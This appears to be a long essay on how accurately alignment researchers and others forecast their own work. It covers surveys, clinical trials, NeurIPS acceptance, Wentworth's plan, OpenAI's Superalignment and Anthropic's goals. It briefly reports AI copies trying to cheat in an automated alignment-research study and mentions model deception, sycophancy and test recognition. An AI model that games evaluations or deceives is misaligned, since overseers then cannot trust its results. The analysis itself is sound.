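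A gap like this suggests that people may be conforming to a norm most of them don't share. Someone who privately expects AGI in 15 years, but thinks everyone else expects it in four, has a reason to keep quiet or name an earlier date. If enough people do this, they mostly hear early dates from each other and continue to misjudge what the others expect.

But the gap could arise even if everyone reports honestly. Suppose that 30% of researchers expect AGI within five years and write about it five times as often as the rest. They would then produce 68% of what their colleagues read on the subject (1.5 / 2.2), and a reader could easily conclude that most of the field agreed with them. To establish misreporting, someone would have to compare what the same people say in public and in private, but the survey respondents gave only their own view and their guess about others' views.

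Funding may also mislead people about what their peers think. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* includes a parallel survey of about 250 people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Respondents predicted that their community would rate the promise of work on AI and other existential risks at 4.43 out of 5, but the actual average was 3.84. Their predictions were closer to how large funders spend their money than to what members thought. Alignment researchers may similarly judge the field's mood from the organizations with the most money and the best-known leaders.

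The sample is another reason for caution. AE Studio recruited nearly all the alignment researchers by posting on LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss the dangers of AI. One reader who abandoned the survey halfway suspected that it mainly attracted junior people with time to spare. AE Studio replied that about 80% of respondents had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year. In addition, 18% said they led or helped lead an alignment organization.

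That is a reasonable defence of the respondents' experience, but it doesn't show that they represent the field. The survey team counted a prediction about colleagues as wrong if it differed from the other respondents' answers. If researchers who expect AGI soon were too busy to fill in the form, the respondents' predictions may have been right for the community as a whole.

### Who rewards gloom?

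Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, argues in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom* that people who warn about AI often benefit from doing so. He writes that some entrepreneurs use the supposed danger of their technology to interest investors, on the reasoning that anything able to destroy the world must be valuable. Large companies can use the same fears to argue for rules that burden their competitors. Warnings also attract cheap publicity and let a company present its own product as the safe one.

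Ng describes how this might change a person gradually. Someone makes a mild statement about the dangers of AI, receives praise or attention, and makes a stronger one. After a few rounds they feel obliged to stay consistent with what they have said. If he is right, signalling pessimism can make someone sincerely pessimistic.

An obvious objection is that optimism is rewarded too, particularly by employers. An AI company that wants to release a model would probably rather promote a safety researcher who thinks its methods will work than one who expects them to fail. Staff who own shares have a further reason to hope that customers and regulators feel reassured. Outside the companies, a funder is unlikely to renew a grant for an agenda that its own leader calls hopeless. AE Studio found that many leaders of alignment organizations were extremely optimistic by temperament. Their optimism may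 be why they became leaders, and it evidently didn't prevent them from doing so.

Most of the rewards Ng describes are for claims about AI's danger and power, while an employer mainly cares whether its safety work will succeed. So even if Ng is right about every incentive he lists, it doesn't follow that researchers understate their own agendas' chances of success.

A pessimistic statement also reveals more about the speaker's beliefs when making it is risky. Someone who works elsewhere risks little by doubting a company's safety methods, and may even please their friends. An employee who says the same thing in public risks a promotion or a job, so their pessimism is better evidence of a sincere belief, though that belief may still be wrong.

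Ng writes that the motives behind any specific person's actions "are hard to guess", and that he prefers to argue about policies on their merits. He also declares an interest, as he strongly supports open-source AI, which new safety rules could restrict.

### Two gloomy researchers

A researcher might give the field a 10% chance of solving alignment in time but give their own agenda a 60% chance of reaching its goal. A wish for funding could produce these estimates, but so could honest self-selection, and both estimates could be correct if the agenda solves only part of the problem.

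Comparing the 10% with what the researcher tells other audiences would help detect signalling. If they tell funders 10% but colleagues over lunch 30%, the pitch is probably affecting the number. If they also say 10% to researchers on rival agendas, who won't enjoy hearing it and have no money to give, they probably mean it.

The other case is a researcher who is pessimistic about both the field and their own agenda but keeps working. People in the field joke that some safety researchers think most safety research is useless and the others think all of it is. Continuing to work doesn't prove that a researcher who says this is privately more hopeful.

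A researcher who stays with an agenda may think it is unlikely to succeed but still better than the alternatives. Someone who gives their agenda a 3% chance of preventing a catastrophe, and anything else they could do a 1% chance, should stay where they are. Researchers may also stay because they like their colleagues or need the salary.

More specific decisions are better evidence of what researchers believe. Suppose a team leader says there is a 5% chance that a method will work on large models by next year, then hires three people whose jobs will make sense only if it does. Unless early hiring is very cheap or success would be extremely valuable, the leader probably puts the chance above 5%. This case also fits the low-bar motive better than the neglect motive, since calling one's own agenda hopeless is unlikely to help raise money for it.

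### Can incentives explain any statement?

The central objection to explaining pessimism as signalling is that incentives can explain any estimate a researcher gives. One can say that a hopeful researcher wants a grant, a gloomy one wants to look rigorous, and one who says 50% wants to look balanced. If the theory fits every possible answer, the researcher's actual answer is no evidence for it.

I think this objection defeats most casual accusations of signalling, including many that are probably true. Such an accusation becomes testable only when someone says in advance which audience rewards gloom, and about what. If the accusation is right, the same researcher should sound gloomier in front of that audience than in private, and the difference should shrink or reverse in front of an audience that rewards hope.

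A series of dated estimates from one person, such as John Wentworth's, can help test for signalling if it also records the audience for each estimate. But new evidence could also explain why the estimates changed. A cleaner test would randomly assign researchers to answer the same question either anonymously or under their own names, with no money depending on the answer. If the named group were no more pessimistic, that would be evidence against signalling to a general audience of colleagues and readers.

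Such a test could miss a modest effect, because the field is small. If researchers' probabilities vary with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, a comparison of two groups of 50 would reliably detect only a difference of about 14 points or more. Finding no difference would rule out that researchers routinely lower 40% to 15%, but not that they lower their estimates by five points.

Scoring public forecasts can't replace this test. Suppose researchers privately give their agendas a 40% chance of success, say 20% in public, and succeed 20% of the time. Their public forecasts would misreport their beliefs but would be well calibrated, and would score better than honest forecasts, because the signalling cancelled their optimism.

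## What happened when researchers' forecasts of their own work were scored

Scoring a forecast shows how far off it was and in which direction, but not why. In medicine and machine learning, researchers have estimated probabilities for their own projects before the outcomes were known, and they were mostly too optimistic. People who forecast other researchers' projects were often too optimistic as well, so being involved in a project may not be the main reason.

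### Investigators and their clinical trials

For *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (2022), Benjamin, Hey and colleagues emailed the principal investigators of 4,443 newly registered trials. Principal investigators lead their trials, so they were insiders with a lot at stake. The 740 who replied gave the probability of three events in their own trial: a statistically significant result in favour of the treatment, recruitment of the planned number of patients, and completion by the date in the trial's public registration. By 2019, enough trials had finished or missed their deadlines to score the forecasts.

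| Event | Trials scored | Mean forecast | How often it happened | Brier score | Brier score from base rate | Ranking ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 104 | 59.6% | 43.3% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Full recruitment | 281 | 78.8% | 42.7% | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| On-time completion | 536 | 72.2% | 13.4% | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.55 |

The base-rate score is what someone would get by always forecasting the historical frequency for trials in general. Ranking ability is the chance that a trial in which the event happened had a higher forecast than one in which it didn't. Random guessing would give 0.5.

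The investigators were too optimistic about all three events, least about the scientific results and most about timing. More than half put the chance of full recruitment at 90% or higher, and 22% put the chance of a positive result that high. A trial's design does not normally justify that much confidence in a positive result. If a trial has an 80% chance of detecting the effect its designers assume, investigators should rarely be more than 80% sure of a positive result, even if they are certain that the treatment works that well.

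When forecasting positive results, the researchers scored no better than someone who always says 50%, although they had some ability to tell which trials were more likely to succeed. Poor calibration raised their Brier score by about 0.06, roughly cancelling the benefit of that ability. A funder who had known to subtract 16 percentage points from every forecast would have scored about 0.22. The forecasts of completion dates contained almost no such information, and the funder would have done far better by saying 27%, the historical frequency, every time.

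Only 16.7% of the 4,443 investigators replied. If the non-respondents' trials turned out as well as the respondents' did, the whole group would have been right on average about positive results if non-respondents had given them an average chance of 40%, which is quite possible. For the group to have been right about on-time completion, non-respondents would have had to give it an average chance of less than 2%, which is implausible. The respondents resembled a sample of non-respondents in most ways that Benjamin and colleagues could check, such as how often other researchers cited them.

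The results also depend on which trials had resolved. Benjamin and colleagues stopped collecting data once about 100 trials had reported a main result, and these trials were larger and at a later stage than most. They suspect that trials with positive results report sooner, in which case the true rate of positive results was below 43% and the investigators were even more optimistic than they seem. The timing figures are probably biased the other way, because a trial counted as late as soon as its deadline passed, even if it was still running, while a trial with a distant deadline didn't count at all. Of 7,327 comparable trials that had finished, 27% did so on time. When historical frequencies replace the sample's own outcomes, the gaps shrink to 11 points for positive results, 25 for recruitment and 45 for timing, but their order stays the same.

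It is less clear whether the investigators believed their forecasts. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that some may have felt they should express more confidence in their own trials than they had. Others may have thought that a responsible investigator should be undecided before a trial starts, which would explain why 50% was the most common forecast for a positive result. Nobody paid them for accuracy, and nearly all their answers were multiples of five, so some may not have thought very hard.

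### Authors and their papers

A survey of machine-learning researchers, reported in *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions* (2022), gives better evidence about sincerity. Four days after the submission deadline for NeurIPS 2021, a leading conference in the field, Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues asked authors for the probability that each of their papers would be accepted. They reminded authors that the conference had accepted about 21% of papers over the previous four years. The median answer was 70%, and the conference accepted 25.8% of papers.

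Forecasts of up to 35% matched the acceptance rate quite well. Above that, the acceptance rate didn't rise with the forecast, so an author who said 90% had no better chance than one who said 40%. Fewer than 15% of forecasts were below 40%, so most of them didn't help identify which papers were more likely to be accepted.

The authors had little to gain by exaggerating. Rastogi and colleagues told them that their answers could not affect any decision, and that co-authors, reviewers and the people choosing papers would not see them during the review. These conditions come close to the anonymity test for motivated reporting, and the authors were still too optimistic. Rastogi and colleagues concede that an author who feared even a small chance of a leak would have had a reason to exaggerate. I doubt this fear could explain most of a 44-point gap, especially since authors would have had to suspect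 the organizers of breaking an explicit promise.

The response rate doesn't explain the overestimate either. The survey received 9,907 answers, about 27% of the possible total. For all the authors to have been right on average, nonrespondents would have had to give their papers about a 10% chance, half the rate they had just read. Respondents' papers did about as well as the rest.

Presumably all authors submit papers they think are good, and the 21% acceptance rate already reflected that. To justify an estimate of 70%, an author needed a reason to think their paper was much better than the other submissions, and most authors can't have had one.

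Reviewing was so noisy that even a very good paper didn't justify much confidence in acceptance. In another experiment at the same conference, two independent committees assessed 10% of the papers and disagreed about 23% of those. If each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers, it rejected roughly 45% of those the other accepted. So even an author who knew that one committee had accepted their paper should have estimated only about a 55% chance that the other would too. The median author, without that knowledge, estimated a 70% chance of acceptance.

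Experience helped a little. Authors invited to oversee the conference's reviewing had an average Brier score of 0.33, and those invited as ordinary reviewers 0.36. Authors invited to neither role did worse. But even the senior researchers, who had seen many papers rejected, didn't apply the 21% base rate to their own. Predicting 21% for every paper would have scored about 0.2.

Reading the reviews didn't reliably make authors more modest either. In over 30% of answers about papers the conference later rejected, authors said the reviews had improved their opinion of the paper. This looks like motivated belief, but some authors with bad reviews had already withdrawn their papers, and reviewers sometimes point out strengths an author had missed.

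### Cancer research

Not all forecasts of research are too hopeful. *Experts Struggle To Predict Trial Outcomes* (2018), a very short item in Clinical Research News, reports on a talk by Jonathan Kimmelman, a bioethicist who also worked on the survey of principal investigators. According to the headline, experts tend to be too pessimistic about trials, but the item gives no figures. Benjamin and colleagues describe an earlier study in which cancer experts had little skill at predicting whether trials would succeed and often gave extreme, overconfident forecasts. That study didn't focus on the people running the trials. Experts may therefore be more pessimistic than researchers forecasting their own work, but the evidence for their pessimism is thin.

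People who plan cancer trials seem to be optimistic about the treatments they test. To decide how many patients they need, they have to assume how well the treatment will work. Zakeri, Noticewala and colleagues compared these assumptions with the results of large American trials published between 2007 and 2017 in *Optimism Bias in Contemporary National Clinical Trial Network Phase 3 Trials*. A team that planned for a treatment to cut the rate of deaths or relapses by 30% would typically have seen a cut of about 12%. Only 22% of the trials found a statistically significant benefit on their main measure.

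These assumptions are not pure forecasts, because a trial needs fewer patients to detect a larger effect, so a team that can run only a small trial has a reason to assume a large effect without believing in it. The error also shrank over time among trials that found no significant effect. Their ratio of the observed to the assumed rate of bad outcomes fell from 1.86 in 1955–2006 to 1.30 in the later period, so an old estimate of the bias may be badly out of date even within one field.

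Cancer researchers can be too optimistic about other people's work. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, researchers forecast whether a replication project would reproduce published laboratory results. On average, they gave a 75% chance that a repeated experiment would again find a statistically significant effect, but none of the five with results did. If 75% had been right and the experiments were independent, the chance of five failures would have been about one in a thousand. Researchers with the most expertise in the specific topic were less accurate, but more widely cited researchers were more accurate. The forecasters had no stake in the replications, but they may have felt attached to their field's published results.

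### When would there be a COVID-19 vaccine?

The clearest case of pessimism comes from the pandemic. In late June 2020, Kane, Moyer and colleagues asked 28 vaccine experts when three milestones would occur in the United States or Canada, for *Expert Forecasts of COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timelines* (2020). According to Carnegie Mellon University's *McGill-CMU Study* (2020), the experts' best guesses were March 2021 for results from a large trial, March or April for a vaccine available to people at highest risk, and September or October for one available to the general public.

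All three happened sooner than the experts had forecast. Large trials had reported good results by December 2020, American health workers got their first doses that month, and the general public could get vaccinated in late spring. The vaccine reached people at high risk before even the experts' average "soonest" date, February 2021. The experts had also given a 40% chance that the first large trial would fail. Kane, Moyer and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Relationship between lay and expert perceptions of COVID-19 vaccine development timelines* that the experts had been too pessimistic, as had more than 2,000 members of the public who gave similar dates. American officials had been suggesting early 2021 for the general public, which most of the experts thought was too soon, but the officials turned out to be closer than the experts.

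Of the 28 experts, 20 worked in academia, six in industry and two in government. Kane and colleagues recruited them through one team member's contacts and from among people who had written review articles, and did not report whether any was developing a COVID-19 vaccine. Most probably worked in vaccine research but not on the projects that would determine the date.

Sarah Gilbert, who led the Oxford vaccine team, sounded much more hopeful about her own project. In April 2020 she was 80% confident that the vaccine would work, according to ITV's *Coronavirus vaccine could be ready by Autumn, says Oxford Professor Sarah Gilbert* (2020). Business Insider reported that she called the headline date of September "just about possible if everything goes perfectly". Asked about the date again in BBC's *An interview with Sarah Gilbert* (2020), she said that it depended on what "ready" meant and was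 very difficult to predict. The vaccine did work, and British regulators authorized it at the end of December. Missing the September date isn't evidence of optimistic bias, because that date was a best case.

Ownership is only one possible reason for the difference. The experts knew that vaccines normally take many years, and they may not have allowed enough for what governments would spend to get this one quickly. Forecasts of near-term events also tend to err on the late side, because nobody can predict a date before today, while a few people will name one years away. All 28 were also forecasting the same event, so if the first vaccines had failed, the same answers would have looked too optimistic.

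### Timing, success and ownership

| Forecast | Was it the forecaster's own project? | Average forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial has a positive result | Yes | 60% | 43% |
| Trial recruits in full | Yes | 79% | 43% |
| Trial finishes on time | Yes | 72% | 13% |
| NeurIPS accepts the paper | Yes | 68% | 26% |
| Cancer experiment replicates | No | 75% | 0 of 5 |
| Public can get a COVID-19 vaccine | Probably not, for most | September–October 2021 | Late spring 2021 |

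The principal investigators overstated the odds of a positive result by a factor of about 2, of full recruitment by 5, and of on-time completion by 17. NeurIPS authors overstated the odds of acceptance by a factor of 6. The largest error was about timing, as the planning fallacy would predict, but errors about success can also be large.

The factor of 17 makes the timing error look bigger than it may be, because a trial counts as a failure whether it closes a week late or five years late. If the logarithms of trial durations follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of half a doubling, investigators who expect 72% of trials to meet a deadline that only 13% meet are underestimating the typical duration by a factor of about 1.8. With a standard deviation of a quarter of a doubling, the factor is about 1.3. The vaccine experts overestimated the time to their last two milestones by factors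 of roughly 1.4 and 1.6. By this measure, the two groups may have made errors of similar size in opposite directions.

All the forecasts by owners in the table were too optimistic, and the vaccine experts, who mostly weren't owners, were too pessimistic. This fits the idea that ownership makes people hopeful, but the cancer replications and two findings from social science don't. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed 53,298 forecasts made on a platform where researchers post their projects. For the 66 projects with results, forecasters overestimated treatment effects on average, though their average forecast was a good guide to which effects would be larger. *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial* similarly found that academics and policy practitioners were too ready to expect a trial to succeed. Self-described experts were especially slow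 to change their minds after receiving discouraging information.

People who know little may give answers near 50%, which would make them overestimate rare events and underestimate common ones, whoever owned the project. That could explain some of the errors about positive results, but it can't explain why investigators gave 72% to something that happened 13% of the time, since this tendency should raise an estimate from 13% to 50% at most.

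A fair test of whether researchers' involvement in a project affects their forecasts needs insiders and outsiders to forecast the same projects. Atanasov, Diamantaras and colleagues (2020), in *Wisdom of the expert crowd prediction of response*, did this for one trial each in stroke, multiple sclerosis and motor neurone disease. Some of the 71 neurologists were co-investigators on the trials, and they were about as accurate as the independent experts. Benjamin and colleagues add that the co-investigators were no more optimistic about the treatments. Neither group did well, and only 18% of the forecasters beat a noncommittal forecast.

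This is the most direct evidence against an effect of ownership, but it covers only three trials. A co-investigator may also have much less at stake than the person who designed the trial and raised the money for it. Nobody asked outsiders to forecast the 740 investigators' trials or the NeurIPS authors' papers, so the effect of ownership in those much larger samples is unknown. I suspect ownership adds some optimism to forecasts that would often be too optimistic anyway.

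### What transfers to an alignment agenda

These results apply best to short, well-defined pieces of alignment work. Many alignment researchers submit papers to NeurIPS, and there is no obvious reason they would predict acceptance better than other authors. A promise to finish an experiment by next December resembles a trial's planned completion date. If a funder is told that such a project is 80% likely to finish on time, the funder should probably put the chance well below that.

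An agenda as a whole is different, partly because it may have no deadline. If a researcher predicts only that the agenda will work eventually, errors about positive results matter more than errors about timing. A prediction with a date is open to both kinds of error. Suppose an agenda's leader overestimates as the principal investigators did, giving it a 60% chance of working and a 72% chance of being on time if it works. The leader would then put the chance of success by that date at 43%. If the true chances were 43% for working and 13% for being on time, the chance of success by that date would be about 6%. Nobody knows whether the figures for trials apply to alignment, but a dated estimate for a whole agenda could easily be worse than either of the estimates it combines.

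Agendas also lack an agreed endpoint. Investigators had to register their main measure and target number of patients before the trial began, which made it hard to claim success by changing the goal. The experts who tried to score old predictions about medical innovations for *Development of a Group Judgment Process for Forecasts of Health Care Innovations* had no criteria fixed in advance. They disagreed about whether new anticoagulant drugs had done enough good to count as a breakthrough. They also disagreed about whether a 2001 panel had been right to think it very unlikely that doctors would transplant animal organs into people, because it hadn't happened yet but still might. Surgeons have since transplanted pig hearts and kidneys into living patients. Someone scoring an alignment agenda would also have to decide how much benefit counts as success and how long to wait before judging a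 prediction.

Alignment's lack of a base rate is harder to work around. Thousands of earlier trials show how often trials finish on time, and that rate was far more accurate than the forecasts of the people in charge. Anyone correcting an insider's estimate of an alignment agenda has to borrow a rate from another field. Even a real history can mislead. The vaccine experts had one and were too pessimistic, probably because much more money and effort went into this vaccine than into earlier ones. The same could happen in alignment if funding grows quickly or AI systems take over much of the research. A correction based on how slowly such work went in the past would then make some estimates worse.

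## Alignment researchers' forecasts of their own agendas

Clinical investigators have made hundreds of scorable forecasts about their own trials. Alignment researchers have seldom put a public date or probability on their own agendas, and most of the forecasts they have made aren't due yet, so their record is too thin to give an error rate for the field. But a few of their forecasts are detailed enough to follow from year to year, and some of the people who made them have explained what went wrong.

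### Agent foundations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that did much of the early work on agent foundations, was among the first to lower its hopes. At the end of 2020 it told supporters that the research it began in 2017 had progressed more slowly than hoped, and that its leaders no longer had enough confidence in that research to keep it as their main effort. In 2024 MIRI made policy and public communication its priority because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. MIRI had never published a target date or probability of success for the 2017 research, so nobody can say how far off its expectations were. The admission is fairly credible because a charity gains little by telling donors that its research has failed, although it also fitted MIRI's message that alignment is very hard.

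A year after that admission, John Wentworth gave his own agent foundations programme a better than even chance of working before AGI arrived. The programme centres on abstraction. Wentworth thinks very different minds tend to form the same concepts, such as "tree", because of how the world is structured. A mathematical theory of those concepts could help people find them inside an AI and use them to give it a good goal.

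In *The Plan*, John Wentworth explained why he expected to move faster than MIRI had. He thought MIRI had asked slightly the wrong questions by focusing on how to design a safe AGI instead of studying agents in general, from bacteria to markets. He may be right, but the students in the planning fallacy experiments also had specific explanations for their earlier delays, and those explanations didn't make their next predictions more accurate.

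He disclosed a more precise estimate a year later in *The Plan − 2022 Update*. He had privately expected the plan to take about eight years, with three for the core theory and five to make it work in practice. His better-than-even chance already allowed for the planning fallacy and unpleasant surprises. His median estimate for AGI was 10–15 years away, so if AGI took 12, the plan could take 50% longer than expected and still be in time.

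People soon confused the two dates. The blurb for The Bayesian Conspiracy's podcast episode *The Plan (to align AI), with John Wentworth* (2023) said Wentworth thought we could align AI "in 10-15 years". Wentworth had encouraged the mistake in his 2022 update by describing the plan as optimistic about solving alignment in the next 10–15 years.

His shorter-term forecasts have mostly gone badly. In 2021 he hoped to have efficient algorithms for extracting abstractions ready to demonstrate by mid-2022. That "basically didn't happen", partly because he spent much of the year at conferences and training newcomers. He also expected the field to agree on its main questions and tools within about five years, or around now. In 2022 he thought this was happening ahead of schedule, and gave a 40% chance that within a year or two the field would converge on decoding the internal language of neural networks.

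Overall, he became slightly more optimistic in 2022. Theory had gone considerably faster than he expected, and practice slightly slower. He called this a potential red flag, because it can mean a theory is losing touch with reality, but he thought the difference was too small to worry about yet.

The main advance he reported in *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) was again theoretical. His new framework, natural latents, could handle approximate cases that his earlier mathematics could not. He and his colleague David Lorell then spent three or four months trying to build an image editor based on the framework. The editor didn't work very well, they learned little from the attempt, and they came to regard it as a major mistake.

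By the end of 2024 Wentworth had largely given up hope that the field would soon mature, and he put the chance of a good outcome "definitely below 50%". In 2021 he had estimated something slightly different, the chance that his plan would work in time. If the plan's success would bring about a good outcome, that chance must also have fallen below 50%, because it can't exceed the chance of a good outcome.

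Wentworth and Lorell also estimated that they needed to be three or four times as productive to be on track. If five years of the original eight-year schedule remained, the work would take 15 to 20 years at their current pace. Wentworth thought the necessary gain was plausible because he estimated that working with Lorell had already tripled his output.

He did not blame his lower odds on his own research. When a reader asked in 2024 how hard it had been to get from theory to practice, he replied that it had gone about as he expected. He had been wrong in forecasting that other researchers would converge on his questions. People who choose an agenda because they rate it highly will tend to overestimate how many others will adopt it, which makes a plan that depends on those others look more likely to succeed than it is.

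Wentworth gave no date or probability in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025). He described his and Lorell's search for "the next foothold" as wide open and very exploratory. Unsolved theoretical problems included how minds represent natural concepts and where the laws connecting those concepts come from. He had expected the core theory to take about three years, but it was still unfinished after four, though he had always meant to do some of it alongside the practical work.

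Readers disagree about how much he has achieved. One thought he had made little progress compared with how close he had claimed to be, and suspected that his theory lumps together very different kinds of concept. The same reader ranked him among the best thinkers on alignment, and said they had not followed the work in detail since mid-2024. Another reader compared looking for a formula for good concepts to looking for a formula for a strong economy, which, if the comparison is apt, means eight years was never realistic.

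### OpenAI's four-year target

In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. The team's goal was to solve, within four years, the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team planned to first build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then use many copies of it to work out how to align far more capable systems. OpenAI admitted that success was "not guaranteed" but called the problem tractable, and in the same announcement it invited machine-learning experts to apply for jobs.

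The four-year deadline was a target rather than a best guess. Leike told 80,000 Hours that nobody knew how much time there would be, and that the team wanted an ambitious deadline it could still imagine meeting. In the same interview he said the approach was "pretty likely going to work", but he gave no probability that it would work by 2027.

He was more specific in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP. To be on schedule, the team would need to know after two years which techniques could align the automated researcher, so that most of the remaining work was engineering. After three years, it would need to have mostly finished the automated researcher. These milestones assumed that AI models would be capable enough by then, and he said GPT-4 was not capable enough. If the models were capable enough and the team still missed its goal, it would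 have to tell the public.

The team lasted less than a year. Quartz reported that Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024 and that OpenAI said other research groups would absorb the work. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that it never received the promised 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for chips. Leike had said in 2023 that the computing power was for the problem and not necessarily for his team, so OpenAI could in principle have spent it outside his team. But he had also been "pretty confident" that a good plan would make a strong case for getting even more.

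The team's end is evidence that a research forecast can fail because an employer changes its priorities, not that the team's methods had failed. Technical experts may be no better than anyone else at predicting such changes. Suppose a team leader gives an approach a 70% chance of working within four years if the team keeps its staff and chips, and there is a 50% chance that it will keep them. If the approach can't work otherwise, its chance of working by the deadline is 35%, but a leader who thinks mainly about the research will tend to say 70%.

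Leike moved to Anthropic and kept working towards the same goal, so his milestones can still be checked. The two-year milestone fell in July 2025. Six months later, in *Alignment is not solved*, he wrote that simple interventions were very effective at making current models behave better. But his team had made little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", difficult tasks with no clear way to check the answer, despite working on them for much of 2025. Alignment research is a task of this kind. He argued that an automated researcher might not need a general solution, because people could measure progress in many areas and would still understand its work. A reader could count the milestone as met only by accepting that argument.

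The evidence on the three-year milestone, which fell in July 2026, is better. For Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), researchers gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a problem in which a weak model has to train a stronger one. The score was the share of the performance gap that the training recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong model after weak training} - \text{weak model}}{\text{best the strong model could do} - \text{weak model}}$$

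Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. Over five more days, at a cost of about $18,000, the copies of Claude reached 0.97. Their best method scored 0.94 on new mathematics tasks and 0.47 on coding. But it produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on one of its commercial models. Some of the copies had also tried to cheat.

The researchers had chosen a problem with a single objective score, and they warned that most alignment problems are much less tidy. Anthropic later reported having Claude train other models on its own to do better on public benchmarks of alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy, which also have scores. So by mid-2026 automated researchers could do some alignment research very well, but people still had to choose the problems and check the results. "Mostly finished" seems too generous, though Leike was much closer than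 someone who had expected nothing of the kind by 2026.

An informal poll that Leike mentions gives a rough idea of how useful the automation was by late 2025. Alignment managers at Anthropic were willing to give up 10–25% of their staff to keep access to AI assistants and coding tools. If that was the most they would give up, the tools raised each remaining person's output by about 11–33% (1/0.9 and 1/0.75), which is substantial but far from replacing the researchers. This may understate the current gain, since managers may dislike giving up staff even hypothetically, and the models have improved since.

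The four-year deadline is in July 2027. In January 2026 Leike called the alignment of superintelligence an unsolved problem, and *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) similarly concluded that models were becoming more aligned, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. Solving the problem in the remaining seven months would take an extraordinary acceleration in research, perhaps from the automated researchers.

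Leike has also been too pessimistic. In early 2025 he was nervous enough about deception and cheating in new models to write an internal memo, which he later said "didn't age well". After fairly simple changes to training, one of the worrying behaviours fell to almost zero in Anthropic's tests. By January 2026 he was more optimistic about alignment than he had ever been.

His optimism deserves some caution because he works for a company that sells the models he was describing. He told AXRP in 2023 that it is easy to convince yourself of things you have an incentive to believe, and that people outside a company should therefore check its claims.

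### Dated goals for interpretability

Anthropic aims for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. That deadline is less than a month away if "by 2027" means before the year begins, and about 13 months away if it means before the year ends.

The goal still seemed distant at the start of 2026. Leike wrote then that Anthropic's best overall measure of alignment was automated auditing, in which one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the transcript, without looking inside the model being tested. Anthropic also examined models' internals, for instance to estimate how much a model's behaviour depended on recognizing a test. Such methods were already useful for particular questions about commercial models, but they were not yet the main way of finding problems. Amodei's other estimate, that a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced systems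 would take five to ten years, cannot yet be judged because it refers to 2030–35.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has set no public deadline as prominent as Anthropic's. In 2025 it cut back its work on sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting a model's internal activity into understandable features, after simpler methods did better on a practical test. It later argued for more modest aims than fully reverse-engineering a model. These changes suggest that one approach disappointed the team, but without a dated forecast, readers can't tell how far the results fell short of its expectations.

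Leike described a much clearer goal to AXRP. He would be impressed if researchers used interpretability to learn something new about a reward model as large as GPT-4. A reward model scores another model's answers during training. He thought this was doable but gave no date, so even this fairly clear goal is hard to score. Anthropic's goal has a date but is also hard to score, because it has no clear test of success.

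### Nine predictions about a puzzle game

An exercise by Raymond Arnold, who runs workshops on planning, avoided these problems because its outcomes were clear within minutes. He gave three junior alignment researchers levels of *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game that players normally solve by trial and error. They had to write down a complete plan before making a move, and say how likely each step was to work.

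Each of them decided that the level looked impossible unless some doubtful assumption about the game was true, and put the chance that it was true at about 70%. When it turned out to be false, they tried a second assumption and then a third, again mostly at 70%, although one person went down to 60%. All nine predictions failed.

If these had been nine independent predictions at 70%, the chance of nine failures would have been about one in 50,000. But each person attempted the same level three times, probably with the same misunderstanding, and made another prediction only because the last one had failed. It is safer to count three people than nine predictions, and three failures out of three are statistically compatible with a true success rate as high as 63%, close to 70%. Arnold also had no comparison group from other professions, so the exercise can't show that alignment researchers are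 worse at this kind of prediction than anyone else.

A later group did better. It included more experienced people, several of them pessimists. One found the right plan on the first attempt, and another failed but had given suitably low odds of success. A third made three attempts, giving each about a 50% chance, and was surprised by how unexpected the mistakes were. Experience or pessimism might explain the improvement, but with so few people, it could easily be due to chance.

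Players are sometimes right to raise the probability of an assumption because the puzzle would otherwise be impossible. If a player initially gives the assumption a 10% chance, and thinks there is a 10% chance of some other solution if it is false, then knowing that the designer made the level solvable should raise the assumption's probability to 53% (0.1 / 0.19). If the chance of an overlooked solution is 50% instead, the probability rises only to 18%. So the players may have been too confident that they had considered every solution.

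An alignment researcher can't make even the correct version of this inference, because alignment isn't guaranteed to have a solution. If an agenda depends on a doubtful assumption, the researcher's failure to see another way to solve alignment is no evidence that the assumption is true.

### How much of the record can be scored?

| Forecast | Made by | Due | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
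| Algorithms for abstraction ready to demonstrate | Wentworth, 2021 | Mid-2022 | Missed |
| Field agrees on its questions and tools | Wentworth, 2021 | About now | He had largely given up hope by 2024 |
| Field converges on decoding neural networks (40%) | Wentworth, 2022 | End of 2024 | Probably missed |
| The whole plan takes eight years | Wentworth, 2021 | About 2029 | Open, and behind schedule |
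| Techniques for an automated researcher known | Leike, 2023 | Mid-2025 | Disputable |
| Automated researcher mostly finished | Leike, 2023 | Mid-2026 | Partly met |
| Core problem of superintelligence alignment solved | OpenAI, 2023 | Mid-2027 | Open, and unlikely |
| Interpretability reliably detects most problems | Anthropic, 2025 | 2027 | Open |

Wentworth's 40% is the only one of these forecasts with both a numerical probability and a deadline that has passed. Its outcome is debatable, since respondents to AE Studio's 2024 survey were most excited about interpretability and evaluations. Even if the predicted event did not happen, that is no evidence of bias, because a 40% forecast means the event is more likely not to happen.

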